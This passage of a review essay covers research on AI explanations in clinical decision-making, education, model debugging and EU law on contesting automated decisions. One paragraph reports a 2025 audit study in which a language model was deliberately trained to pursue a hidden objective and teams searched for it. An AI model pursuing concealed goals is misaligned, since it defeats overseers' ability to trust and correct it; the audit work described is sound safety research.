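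Part of that advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it correct for one more patient in 20. Since radiologists followed about nine in ten correct diagnoses, that patient could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a radiologist answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with a step-by-step rationale as with the plain output. When they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the rationale and 89.6% with the plain output, a difference that was not significant. The second check doesn't refute the first, because it had fewer cases and excluded those where the format most affected GPT-4's answer. It remains uncertain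 how much the text itself contributed.

Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). They may have recognised the disease from the images and ignored the text, or read the text without noticing the errors. Neither possibility suggests that they were using the reasoning to check the diagnosis.

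The list did most harm when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth, even though a list appears to guard against settling on one disease too early. In the case of the woman with the painful eye, the correct diagnosis was not on the list. The results for wrong advice come from few patients, however. GPT-4 was wrong about five of the 20 patients with the plain output, seven with the list and four with the rationale. These were not all the same patients, so the list's errors may have been harder to spot.

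### Rationales with cited sources

Checking a rationale should be easier if the system shows where its claims come from. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a language model system that answers questions about skin disease using passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

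Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The pattern behind these totals is less reassuring:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

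Physicians who found no support for a wrong answer almost always rejected it. Those who thought they had found support gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Their judgement of the passages had some value. Among these disagreements, they saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers, compared with 48% of its wrong answers when the physician had been right.

The usual problem is probably a passage that is on topic but doesn't settle the question. Suppose a pregnant woman has severe acne and the system recommends a drug that can harm the fetus. A guideline passage that calls the drug effective for severe acne is genuine and relevant, but it doesn't justify prescribing it during pregnancy. The doctor has to think to check for a statement about pregnancy, because the citation doesn't indicate that one is missing.

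The experiment made checking easier than it would be in a clinic. Physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A busy doctor can skip the sources. But the physicians did not know which guideline or textbook a passage came from, and knowing the source might have helped them judge it.

These results don't show that citations caused the mistakes. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to accept the answer may have read the passages more generously. Only 48 decisions involved a physician who was right and a CORA answer that was wrong. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't rule out that citations prevented more errors than they caused. Part of the overall gain may also come from taking a second look at the question. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge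 these limits and propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove, merely match or contradict them, or with no passages.

### Checking a reason against the patient

Explanations seem to help most with errors that doctors can check against something they know independently of the AI. If a system marks a lesion, a radiologist can look at that spot and see whether there is one, but the mark doesn't help her judge what the system concluded from it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that estimates how far a cancer has spread, found that one kind of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but did not let them evaluate how the software had used those lesions to determine a stage.

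The same limit may explain the poor results with wrong advice on chest X-rays. A box can direct a doctor to a real cloudy patch, and she can confirm that the patch is there, but she needed help deciding whether it is pneumonia, fluid or a tumour, and the box doesn't show that. The biased model's heat map offered a better check in principle, because it visibly highlighted bones instead of lungs, but clinicians had to realise that this discredited the prediction.

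Doctors can sometimes correct bad advice without a detailed explanation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first tested an AI's treatment recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but much less reliable in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with one of three kinds of advice that differed in how much reasoning they left to the physicians.

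Always following the recommendations would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3%, so they must have overridden or adapted much of the bad advice. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did so in 42.9%, which suggests that giving experts more room to reason doesn't always improve their decisions. These figures don't include physicians who had no AI, so they don't show that the recommendations helped.

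This result looks much better than the one in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, where bad predictions made clinicians less accurate. Critical care specialists decide on fluids and blood pressure drugs every day, so they have firm opinions about a recommended dose. The clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment were not radiologists and may have deferred to the AI about an X-ray. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that expertise explains the gap, but that explanation fits laboratory studies in which people who are good at a task are better at correcting an AI.

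### What these experiments cannot show about patients

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short case descriptions that participants read on a screen. The researchers had already chosen the relevant facts. A doctor on a ward has to find those facts herself and has less time to check a prediction, but she can order another test, ask a colleague or wait an hour to see whether the patient improves. Any of these might reveal a wrong prediction, whether or not it came with an explanation.

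Vignettes also contain more AI errors than a hospital would accept. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the predictions shown came from a biased model, and in the 2022 X-ray experiment a quarter of the advice was wrong. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them. But a doctor who sees one wrong prediction in a hundred may be less alert to it than a participant who has just seen several, so vignettes may underestimate overreliance.

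Some experiments simulate real care more closely. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined a mannequin and reviewed the patient's data, and an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked for a prescription for the next hour. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) used a similar set-up with safe and unsafe recommendations for sepsis. Physicians changed their prescription after seeing the AI's suggestion in 105 of 228 trials. Before they saw it, their doses varied widely even though they had the same information. Researchers can't always say which treatment decision was right, so accuracy is a less obvious measure here than it is for a diagnosis.

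None of the experiments above measured outcomes for real patients. Hospitals have studied these outcomes, but for whole AI alert systems. The Hospitalist summarises a study at one academic hospital in which a system that warned of deteriorating patients reduced the need to escalate their care by 10.4 percentage points (0.8 to 20.1) but did not reduce deaths. The alert was part of a new routine in which nurses and doctors responded together, so the study could not isolate the effect of the AI or of any explanation.

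A trial comparing a sepsis alert alone with the same alert plus its reasons would need about 53,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in mortality from 9.5% to 9.0%. It could more realistically measure whether patients received the right treatment in time, and how many received unnecessary antibiotics because a clinician believed a false alert.

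## Effects on students and teachers

Students may read an explanation to get better at the subject, as well as to get one decision right as doctors do. Neither the medical experiments nor Haag's meta-analysis measured this kind of learning.

Explanation features appear in several kinds of educational software:

| Software | What it produces | What an explanation might show | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
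| Dropout or grade prediction | The probability that a student will fail | The habits that raised the risk, such as watching lectures late | Advisers and teachers |
| Teacher dashboard | Predictions for a whole class | The factors that weigh most for the class or for one pupil | Teachers |
| Tutoring system | A hint | Why the system thinks the student needs it | Students |
| Exercise recommender | The next exercise | How hard the exercise is for this student | Students |
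| Automated grading | A score | The ideas or words that the system recognised in the answer | Students and teachers |

For automated grading in science, ETS's *Explainable AI in STEM Education* gives the example of showing a teacher whether the system recognised an idea such as photosynthesis in a pupil's answer.

### What researchers have studied

Researchers have worked more on producing explanations than on studying how they affect students and teachers. Abu-Rasheed, Cukurova and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Ed*, argue that the field has focused on technical work and still has to evaluate whether explanations help anyone learn. According to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), most earlier studies applied a single explanation method to the researchers' own prediction model. Choi, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable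 Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found that SHAP was the most common method for explaining predictions of student performance in computer science and related subjects. Researchers mostly used it to describe the whole model and seldom to explain an individual student's prediction.

Reviews of this research therefore contain more about methods and problems than about effects. Altukhi and Pradhan (2026), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Education*, extracted 95 challenges but only five advances from 35 articles. An earlier review of 19 studies found 62 challenges. *The Review of Studies on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Educational Research* also covers 35 studies, and says only that transparency "is believed to increase trust". *Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards* (2026) examined 22 empirical studies of dashboards and found a gap between explaining an algorithm and giving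 teachers something they can use in class.

In *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics* (2024), Gunasekara and Saarela examined 10 existing reviews, selected from an initial 49, and found that none discussed how to measure the quality of an explanation.

*Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier studies that tried explained recommendations or hints on real users. Four recorded only whether people accepted the recommendations or what they thought of them, and two measured learning. One of those two ran for a whole semester but had no comparison group. The other, *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019), was the only controlled test of learning among the six. None of the six is listed as measuring the quality of teachers' decisions.

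### Different reasons for the same students

The method a school uses to explain its predictions can affect the explanation more than the course or the students do. *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022) compared five methods on neural networks that predicted who would pass five online courses from EPFL, a Swiss university. The networks used 42 measures of behaviour for each week, such as the time a student spent on quizzes and the share of videos she replayed. In each course, all five methods explained the predictions for the same 100 students.

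The importance scores clustered by method. For example, LIME's scores for a social science course were more like its scores for an engineering course than like another method's scores for the same students. The two versions of SHAP agreed closely, as expected, and LIME differed most from the rest.

In a signal processing course, LIME and CEM were explaining a good model, a network with a balanced accuracy of 93.9%. LIME attributed the predictions to only a few kinds of behaviour, mostly video watching, all in the second half of the course. CEM, which identifies what must be absent for a prediction to hold, also gave weight to the first week. An adviser relying on LIME might therefore wait until halfway through the course to contact students, while one relying on CEM might start immediately.

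The researchers used the structure of the course to try to find out which methods were right. Week 5 builds on skills from week 4, so a model that predicts marks in week 5 should use what students did in week 4. All three methods in this test detected that link at least partly. Week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME did not detect this link and the other two methods found only traces of it. However, nobody knows whether the network used those earlier weeks. If it didn't, LIME correctly left them out.

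Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, interviewed 26 university educators about which LIME and SHAP explanations they trusted most and how they would use them to change their courses. Such interviews help designers make explanations usable. But teachers' trust can't establish which explanation is accurate, because one that fits a teacher's idea of a good student may still misdescribe the model.

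### Explaining a disappointing grade

In large online courses, students often mark each other's essays, and an algorithm can correct for harsh or careless markers. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested how much to tell students about this correction. The idea came from a university class in which some students had a stricter marker than others. Students upset by this calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment, but became upset again when the instructor announced both the original and adjusted grades.

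Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to three versions of the page that showed their grade. The first gave only the grade. The second added that the system had adjusted the grade for the markers' bias and accuracy. The third also listed each marker's original grade and how the system had changed it. Learners then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to mark fairly. Their trust score, from 0 to 6, was the average of these ratings. The study counted learners as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the grade they received.

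| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was disappointing |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and markers' original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than others when they saw only the grade. Explaining the procedure removed this gap, and adding the original grades brought it back. On average, transparency made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.42), so a study that ignored learners' expectations would have missed the pattern.

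Kizilcec's results are more mixed than the usual summary that some transparency builds trust and too much destroys it. Explaining the procedure raised trust by 0.70 points among disappointed learners but lowered it by 0.48 points among other learners, and both differences helped close the gap in trust between them. The six groups averaged only 17 people, and Kizilcec reports no direct test of the 0.70-point rise.

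Few learners could have checked the explanation that seemed to restore trust. It included a reference to "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades" and an assurance that the system allowed for harsh markers. Learners may have responded mainly to the assurance. If a student's essay deserved a higher grade, reassuring her harms her because it makes her less likely to appeal.

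In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested a written account of how essay-marking software worked in general and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially how far it differed from the student's own estimate, which fits Kizilcec's finding about disappointment.

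The explanations may have had no effect because students did not understand them. Hartmann and Hobert (2023) argue in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI* that this problem is common, because most explanations are technical and most users know nothing about AI. But Conijn and colleagues asked students what they needed from the explanations before writing them, so poor wording is not an obvious cause.

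A newer experiment with essay scores from a language model had a different result. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) reports that disclosing how SHAP works significantly increased learners' trust, regardless of their computational thinking (the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could carry out). People who are better at this might be expected to get more out of a technical explanation, so the lack of a difference raises the question of whether learners were responding to the content or just to being offered an explanation.

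### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation can help answer that question. It looks like a reason but contains no information about how the system works, so any effect it has must come from its presence alone. In the nutrition experiment mentioned earlier, uninformative explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (2022), Ooge, Kato and Verbert used a placebo with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on the mathematics website Wiski. The site looks for exercises slightly above a pupil's level, estimates from similar pupils' results how many attempts each will take, and recommends the three that should take the fewest.

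Twelve pupils saw a real explanation after each of five exercises. They read that the next exercise matched their level, and they saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another twelve read that Wiski recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining thirteen saw the recommendation with no explanation.

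Pupils who saw the real explanation scored higher on a combined measure of trust than either of the other groups, and they considered the site more competent and transparent. But when asked directly whether they trusted Wiski's recommendations, they did not report significantly more trust, nor did they report a significantly stronger intention to return. The combined measure includes perceived transparency, so an explanation can raise it without making pupils more willing to rely on the site.

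The placebo had no significant effect compared with no explanation. In this sample, the pupils who saw it gave the site the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. Teenagers may be harder to satisfy with an empty reason than the adults in the nutrition experiment, but groups of 12 and 13 pupils are too small to show that a placebo has no effect. Including the placebo did provide some evidence that the content of the real explanation mattered, which a comparison with no explanation could not have shown.

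Not every pupil wanted an explanation. One admitted not really reading it, and another complained that it stated the expected number of attempts without explaining that number. Ooge and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt explanations to the pupil.

Letting pupils influence the recommendations is another way to make a system easier to understand. In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), 76 middle and high school pupils used a website that recommended exercises. Letting them steer the recommendations did not significantly change their trust in the website, but showing them the effect of their steering increased it. Pupils also seemed to think more about how well they had mastered the material, which a school might reasonably value more than trust.

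### Whether students learn more

Conati and colleagues studied a tutoring system that teaches university students an algorithm for solving problems in which several values must obey a set of rules at once. The system produces hints by comparing a student's clicks with those of 110 earlier users. The developers' software had sorted those users into a group that learned more and a group that learned less, and identified habits typical of each. Frequently resetting the problem, for example, was typical of the group that learned less. If a new student behaves like that group, the system may advise her to use the reset button less.

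A button beside each hint opened three tabs explaining why the student had received the hint, why the system predicted that she would learn little, and where its rules came from. Further pages showed the arithmetic. In one example, the rules for the group that learned less had a total weight of 1,383. The student's behaviour matched rules with a combined weight of 432, which gave a score of 0.31, and matched none of the rules for the group that learned more.

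Of 72 participants, 25 did well enough to receive no hints. The analysis compared 24 students who opened at least one explanation with 17 who had hints without explanations. Students with explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again, but they did not learn significantly more. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement between the first and last tests, compared with 45% for the others (p = 0.7).

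The higher ratings are less reliable because Conati and colleagues excluded six students who could have opened an explanation but never did. Some of the six saw no use for the hints. Any students who felt the same way stayed in the comparison group, which could have lowered its ratings.

Explanations seemed to help less conscientious students learn and to hold back more conscientious ones (p = 0.035). Conati and colleagues suggest that diligent students follow a hint anyway, while others need a reason to. But they tested 11 personal characteristics, and even if none mattered, 11 independent tests would have about a 43% chance of producing at least one result with p < 0.05.

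A follow-up study makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) adapted the explanations for students low in both conscientiousness and need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy mentally demanding tasks. These students used the adapted explanations more, learned more from the system and felt that they understood the hints better.

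Reading ability also mattered in the original experiment, where explanations made the hints less confusing for students with high reading scores and more confusing for those with low scores. The explanations contained a lot of text, and *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, by Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron, lists excessive complexity among the shortcomings of the framework behind the system. The students in the experiment were at university and had some background in computer science, so the same explanations would probably confuse many more readers in a class of twelve-year-olds.

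The most encouraging result on learning comes from Dai and colleagues, who studied 276 pupils aged about 15 or 16 at a Japanese high school. The pupils practised for a mathematics test over a short holiday with 20 exercises that their teachers set and 10 that a system recommended. The system estimated each pupil's mastery of each concept and recommended exercises that should improve the weak areas. Four classes saw only the recommendations. Three classes also saw explanations, which displayed the pupil's current mastery of each concept, the difficulty of each exercise and how much solving it should help.

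Pupils who received explanations improved more and had a better opinion of the system, although they did not solve more exercises. Weaker pupils who viewed more recommendations improved more, while stronger pupils' improvement was more closely related to selecting and solving the recommended exercises.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers assigned whole classes to the two versions. With only seven classes, one good teacher or one distracted class could account for much of the difference. But assigning whole classes also kept pupils with different versions from sitting side by side and comparing screens.

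The gain, if it is real, may have come from the explanation showing pupils which concepts they had not mastered, rather than why the system chose an exercise. A teacher could have pointed out these gaps without a recommender. Dai and colleagues intended the explanation to show pupils their gaps, because they expected pupils to learn more if they knew about them. A third group that saw the mastery chart with no connection to the recommendations would help separate the two effects.

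In education, the person reading an explanation may be the one being assessed, so the explanation can also be a lesson. This is less common in medicine, where a doctor reads the reasons for a sepsis alert about a patient. When a pupil asks a language-model tutor why her answer is wrong, the reply explains the mark and teaches the topic in the same sentences, which makes the two almost impossible to tell apart. The reply may get the chemistry right but misdescribe how the model arrived at the mark. The pupil can still learn from it, but it would mislead a teacher who was checking whether the system marks properly. An explanation can also be accurate but not help a pupil learn to write, for example if it says that her essay scored badly because it resembled other low-scoring essays.

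### What teachers do with explanations

Teachers seem to prefer explanations in the language of their subject. In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* (2025), 41 practising chemistry teachers rated several kinds of explanation for an AI system's recommendations. They understood explanations in terms of chemistry better than those in terms of data. A data-driven explanation might list the test questions that distinguish a group of pupils, while a subject-specific one might state that these pupils confuse mass with amount of substance. Teachers who understood an explanation better tended to trust the system more and accept more of its recommendations.

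These are only correlations, and teachers' views on teaching and whether they expected the system to reduce their work also affected whether they wanted to use it. A teacher who disagrees with grouping pupils by ability may well reject a grouping she understands perfectly.

An explanation that is easy to understand may still leave a teacher unsure what to do. Gunasekara and Saarela found that broad concepts such as "active reading" are easier to explain to teachers, but the measurements behind them are easier to act on. If a dashboard shows that a pupil is at risk because she does not read actively, her teacher has no obvious next step. If it shows that she never makes notes on the text or answers the quizzes about it, the teacher can ask her to start with those.

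Written rationales may help teachers more with feedback than with marks. Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices* summarises an experiment in which educators graded with written explanations from a language model, with highlighted words, or without AI. Those with written explanations gave significantly better feedback than either of the other groups and were much more satisfied than those with highlighted words, but their grading was not significantly more accurate. The summary comes from a company, so it deserves some caution. The feedback could have improved because educators thought harder about the work or because they passed on the model's comments. Students may benefit either way, but in the second case the educator has not checked the comments.

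### When a reason becomes a label

A teacher's expectations may well affect a pupil's results, and an explanation can change those expectations. Gunasekara and Saarela cite a review that lists demographics and school background among the most common inputs for predicting students' performance. If a dashboard gives one of these as a reason for a pupil's risk, the teacher can't change it, but she may start to ask less of the pupil.

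The prediction can then help cause the result it predicts. Suppose the software wrongly flags a capable girl as likely to fail, partly because pupils from her previous school have often failed. Her teacher gives her easier work to protect her confidence. She fails the examination because she has not covered the harder material. The developers add her result to the training data, which strengthens the link between her previous school and failure. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) warn that disclosing algorithmic assessments can have side effects such as feedback loops, though their work does not concern schools.

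Students can also apply a label to themselves. The tutoring system in the experiment by Conati and colleagues showed students its prediction of low learning and the reasons for it. An earlier evaluation had found that the system classified about 84% of users correctly and misjudged roughly one in six. A student wrongly predicted to learn little would read a detailed, orderly argument for a false conclusion about herself. An adult volunteer in a three-hour experiment can probably dismiss this, but a child who uses the system every week may not be able to, and she has little say in whether her school uses it.

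Designers could show only factors that a pupil or teacher can change, such as missed homework. This would give the teacher something to act on and keep the pupil's background out of the explanation. But if the model still uses that background, hiding it would make an unfair flag harder to notice.

Researchers could measure the effect on teachers by giving them identical records of invented pupils, with no flag, a flag alone, or a flag and its reasons, and asking what work each pupil should get next. Some of the flags would have to be wrong. The results would show whether the reasons help teachers to recognise wrongly flagged pupils or persuade teachers to expect less of them.

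## Finding faults in models and contesting decisions

Experiments on users' accuracy do not measure two possible benefits of explanation features. Developers can use explanations to find faults in a model before a hospital or school uses it, and people affected by a decision can use them to challenge it. Either benefit could justify an explanation feature even if it does not improve doctors' or teachers' decisions.

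### A readable model and a dangerous pattern

In the best-known debugging case, a large research project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks predicted best, but a less accurate system of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld from patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk.

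The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights people could read and change.

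Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible readable model:

$$g(\text{risk})=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each of the 46 inputs $x_j$ has its own curve $f_j$, which a person can view as a graph. Ten more terms $f_{ij}$ cover pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The model adds up the scores from these curves and pair terms, and $g$ links the total to a probability. The model ranked a patient who died as riskier than one who survived about 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for a random forest, an opaque ensemble of decision trees.

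The asthma pattern reappeared as a single graph in which asthma lowered the risk score. A developer can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. The model also lowered the score for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma problem. Asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the pattern made the predictions more accurate. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unedited model is good enough for a health insurer, who needs to know how patients fare under normal care, but needs repair before it guides treatment. Somebody has to know both the pattern and the model's purpose to recognise the fault. The case doesn't show how reliably a clinician reviewing 56 such graphs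 would find the dangerous ones.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Post-hoc explanations have also helped to find faults. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined neural networks built like several published systems. Their training images included 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, collected from scientific articles and websites, and a much larger set of X-rays of patients without it, all from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis. They did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

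Saliency maps suggested that the networks may have relied on the markers that show which side of the body is which, whose style differed between the sources. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted these markers. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the markers between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the swaps changed the output significantly more than exchanging random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks had learned how patients were positioned.

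The poor results on Spanish images had shown that something was wrong before the maps did. The maps narrowed the search for the cause, and the swaps proved it. But DeGrave and colleagues found that testing on outside images can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will pass the outside test without having learned anything about lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a precondition for clinical use.

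### When nobody suspects the fault

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect the difference between their sources. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help a developer who has no such suspicion. They planted faults in networks that analysed hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty, so the network learned to associate the tag with that age group. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the planted sign to other images switched its answer to the associated category more than 85% of the time.

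Feature attributions could reveal a visible tag if researchers already knew to look for it. On tagged hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. However, the methods worked poorly when the planted sign was a blurred background. They also gave false alarms, because maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to that same ideal map. A developer therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the network relies on it.

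If she has only untagged images, she has even less evidence. For three of the four attribution methods, maps from faulty and sound networks were only weakly similar on these images (0.35 to 0.39), so the fault may have affected the maps. But to see the difference, she would need to compare her network's maps with those from a sound copy, and maps from two sound networks might differ just as much.

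Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a neural network that identifies dog breeds. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on something the user names, such as stripes.

| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warned about possible planted signs |
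|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty network neutrally instead of favourably. That is some benefit, but none of these groups clearly rejected the network, and the influential training images made people as doubtful about the sound network as about the faulty one. Only participants who received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty network.

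*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown faults. According to its full title, some of them "may be effective". But even if an explanation contains a trace of the fault, a person still has to notice it, and most participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues apparently did not notice enough to reject the network.

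Developers can also search the training data for shortcuts without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one type of shortcut. If such a network can tell COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. These networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness is close to the blur that feature attributions handled badly, so this approach can detect a kind of shortcut that they may miss. But it only finds shortcuts that somebody has thought of. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a broader set of checks, which select images for people to review before training starts.

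Recent audits face the same difficulty. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, the 2026 comparison of lung cancer networks, did not establish whether any network relied on the wrong tissue. Altering the highlighted regions, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would help determine this.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded by using tools to analyse its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and searching the training data. The teams did better than the dog-breed study would suggest, even though they couldn't simply look for a suspicious mark on an image. But they knew they were conducting an audit and could combine several methods, so the exercise doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

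### What people need to challenge a decision

A clinician reads an explanation before acting, and can compare it with the patient and reject the advice. Someone who challenges a decision usually reads the explanation after the decision has been made. They know their own circumstances but not the rule or how it treated other people. They can't reverse the decision themselves, so they need material to convince someone else that it was wrong.

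What she needs depends on the objection. Suppose that software refuses a pupil a place in an advanced class:

| Objection | Example | What the pupil needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The system is missing her last two test results | The values it used |
| It used something it shouldn't have | Her postcode lowered her score | Every factor that affected the result, including small ones |
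| The rule doesn't fit her case | She missed homework because she was in hospital | Which factors were decisive and why they are relevant |
| It treated her inconsistently | A classmate with the same record got a place | The rule and how it applied to both of them |

A list of factors without their values is of little use to a pupil, who can't tell from a bar chart whether a test result is incorrect.

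Counterfactual explanations support some objections but not others. If a pupil who was refused a place learns that ten more marks would have got her in, she knows what to aim for next year but has no reason to think the decision was unfair. Learning that a different address would have got her in gives her a strong ground for complaint, even though she can hardly change where she lives.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

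The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) links explaining decisions to contesting them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A decision under any of these exceptions may use sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law, and in both cases with suitable safeguards.

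Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to know about automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as its significance and likely consequences for them. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes many medical uses because a doctor who weighs an AI's advice makes the decision herself. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

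The leading case on what Article 15(1)(h) requires is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal. Because the explanation did not match the decision, she could not have used it to contest the refusal.

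The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It did not discuss methods such as SHAP, but the words "actually applied" make it hard to see how an explanation that misdescribes the model could satisfy Article 15.

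Companies can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believes that the information contains one, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. This lets an expert body examine material that CK could neither obtain nor understand, but it can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the Court didn't give its judgment until February 2025, and the Vienna court then still had to apply it to her case.

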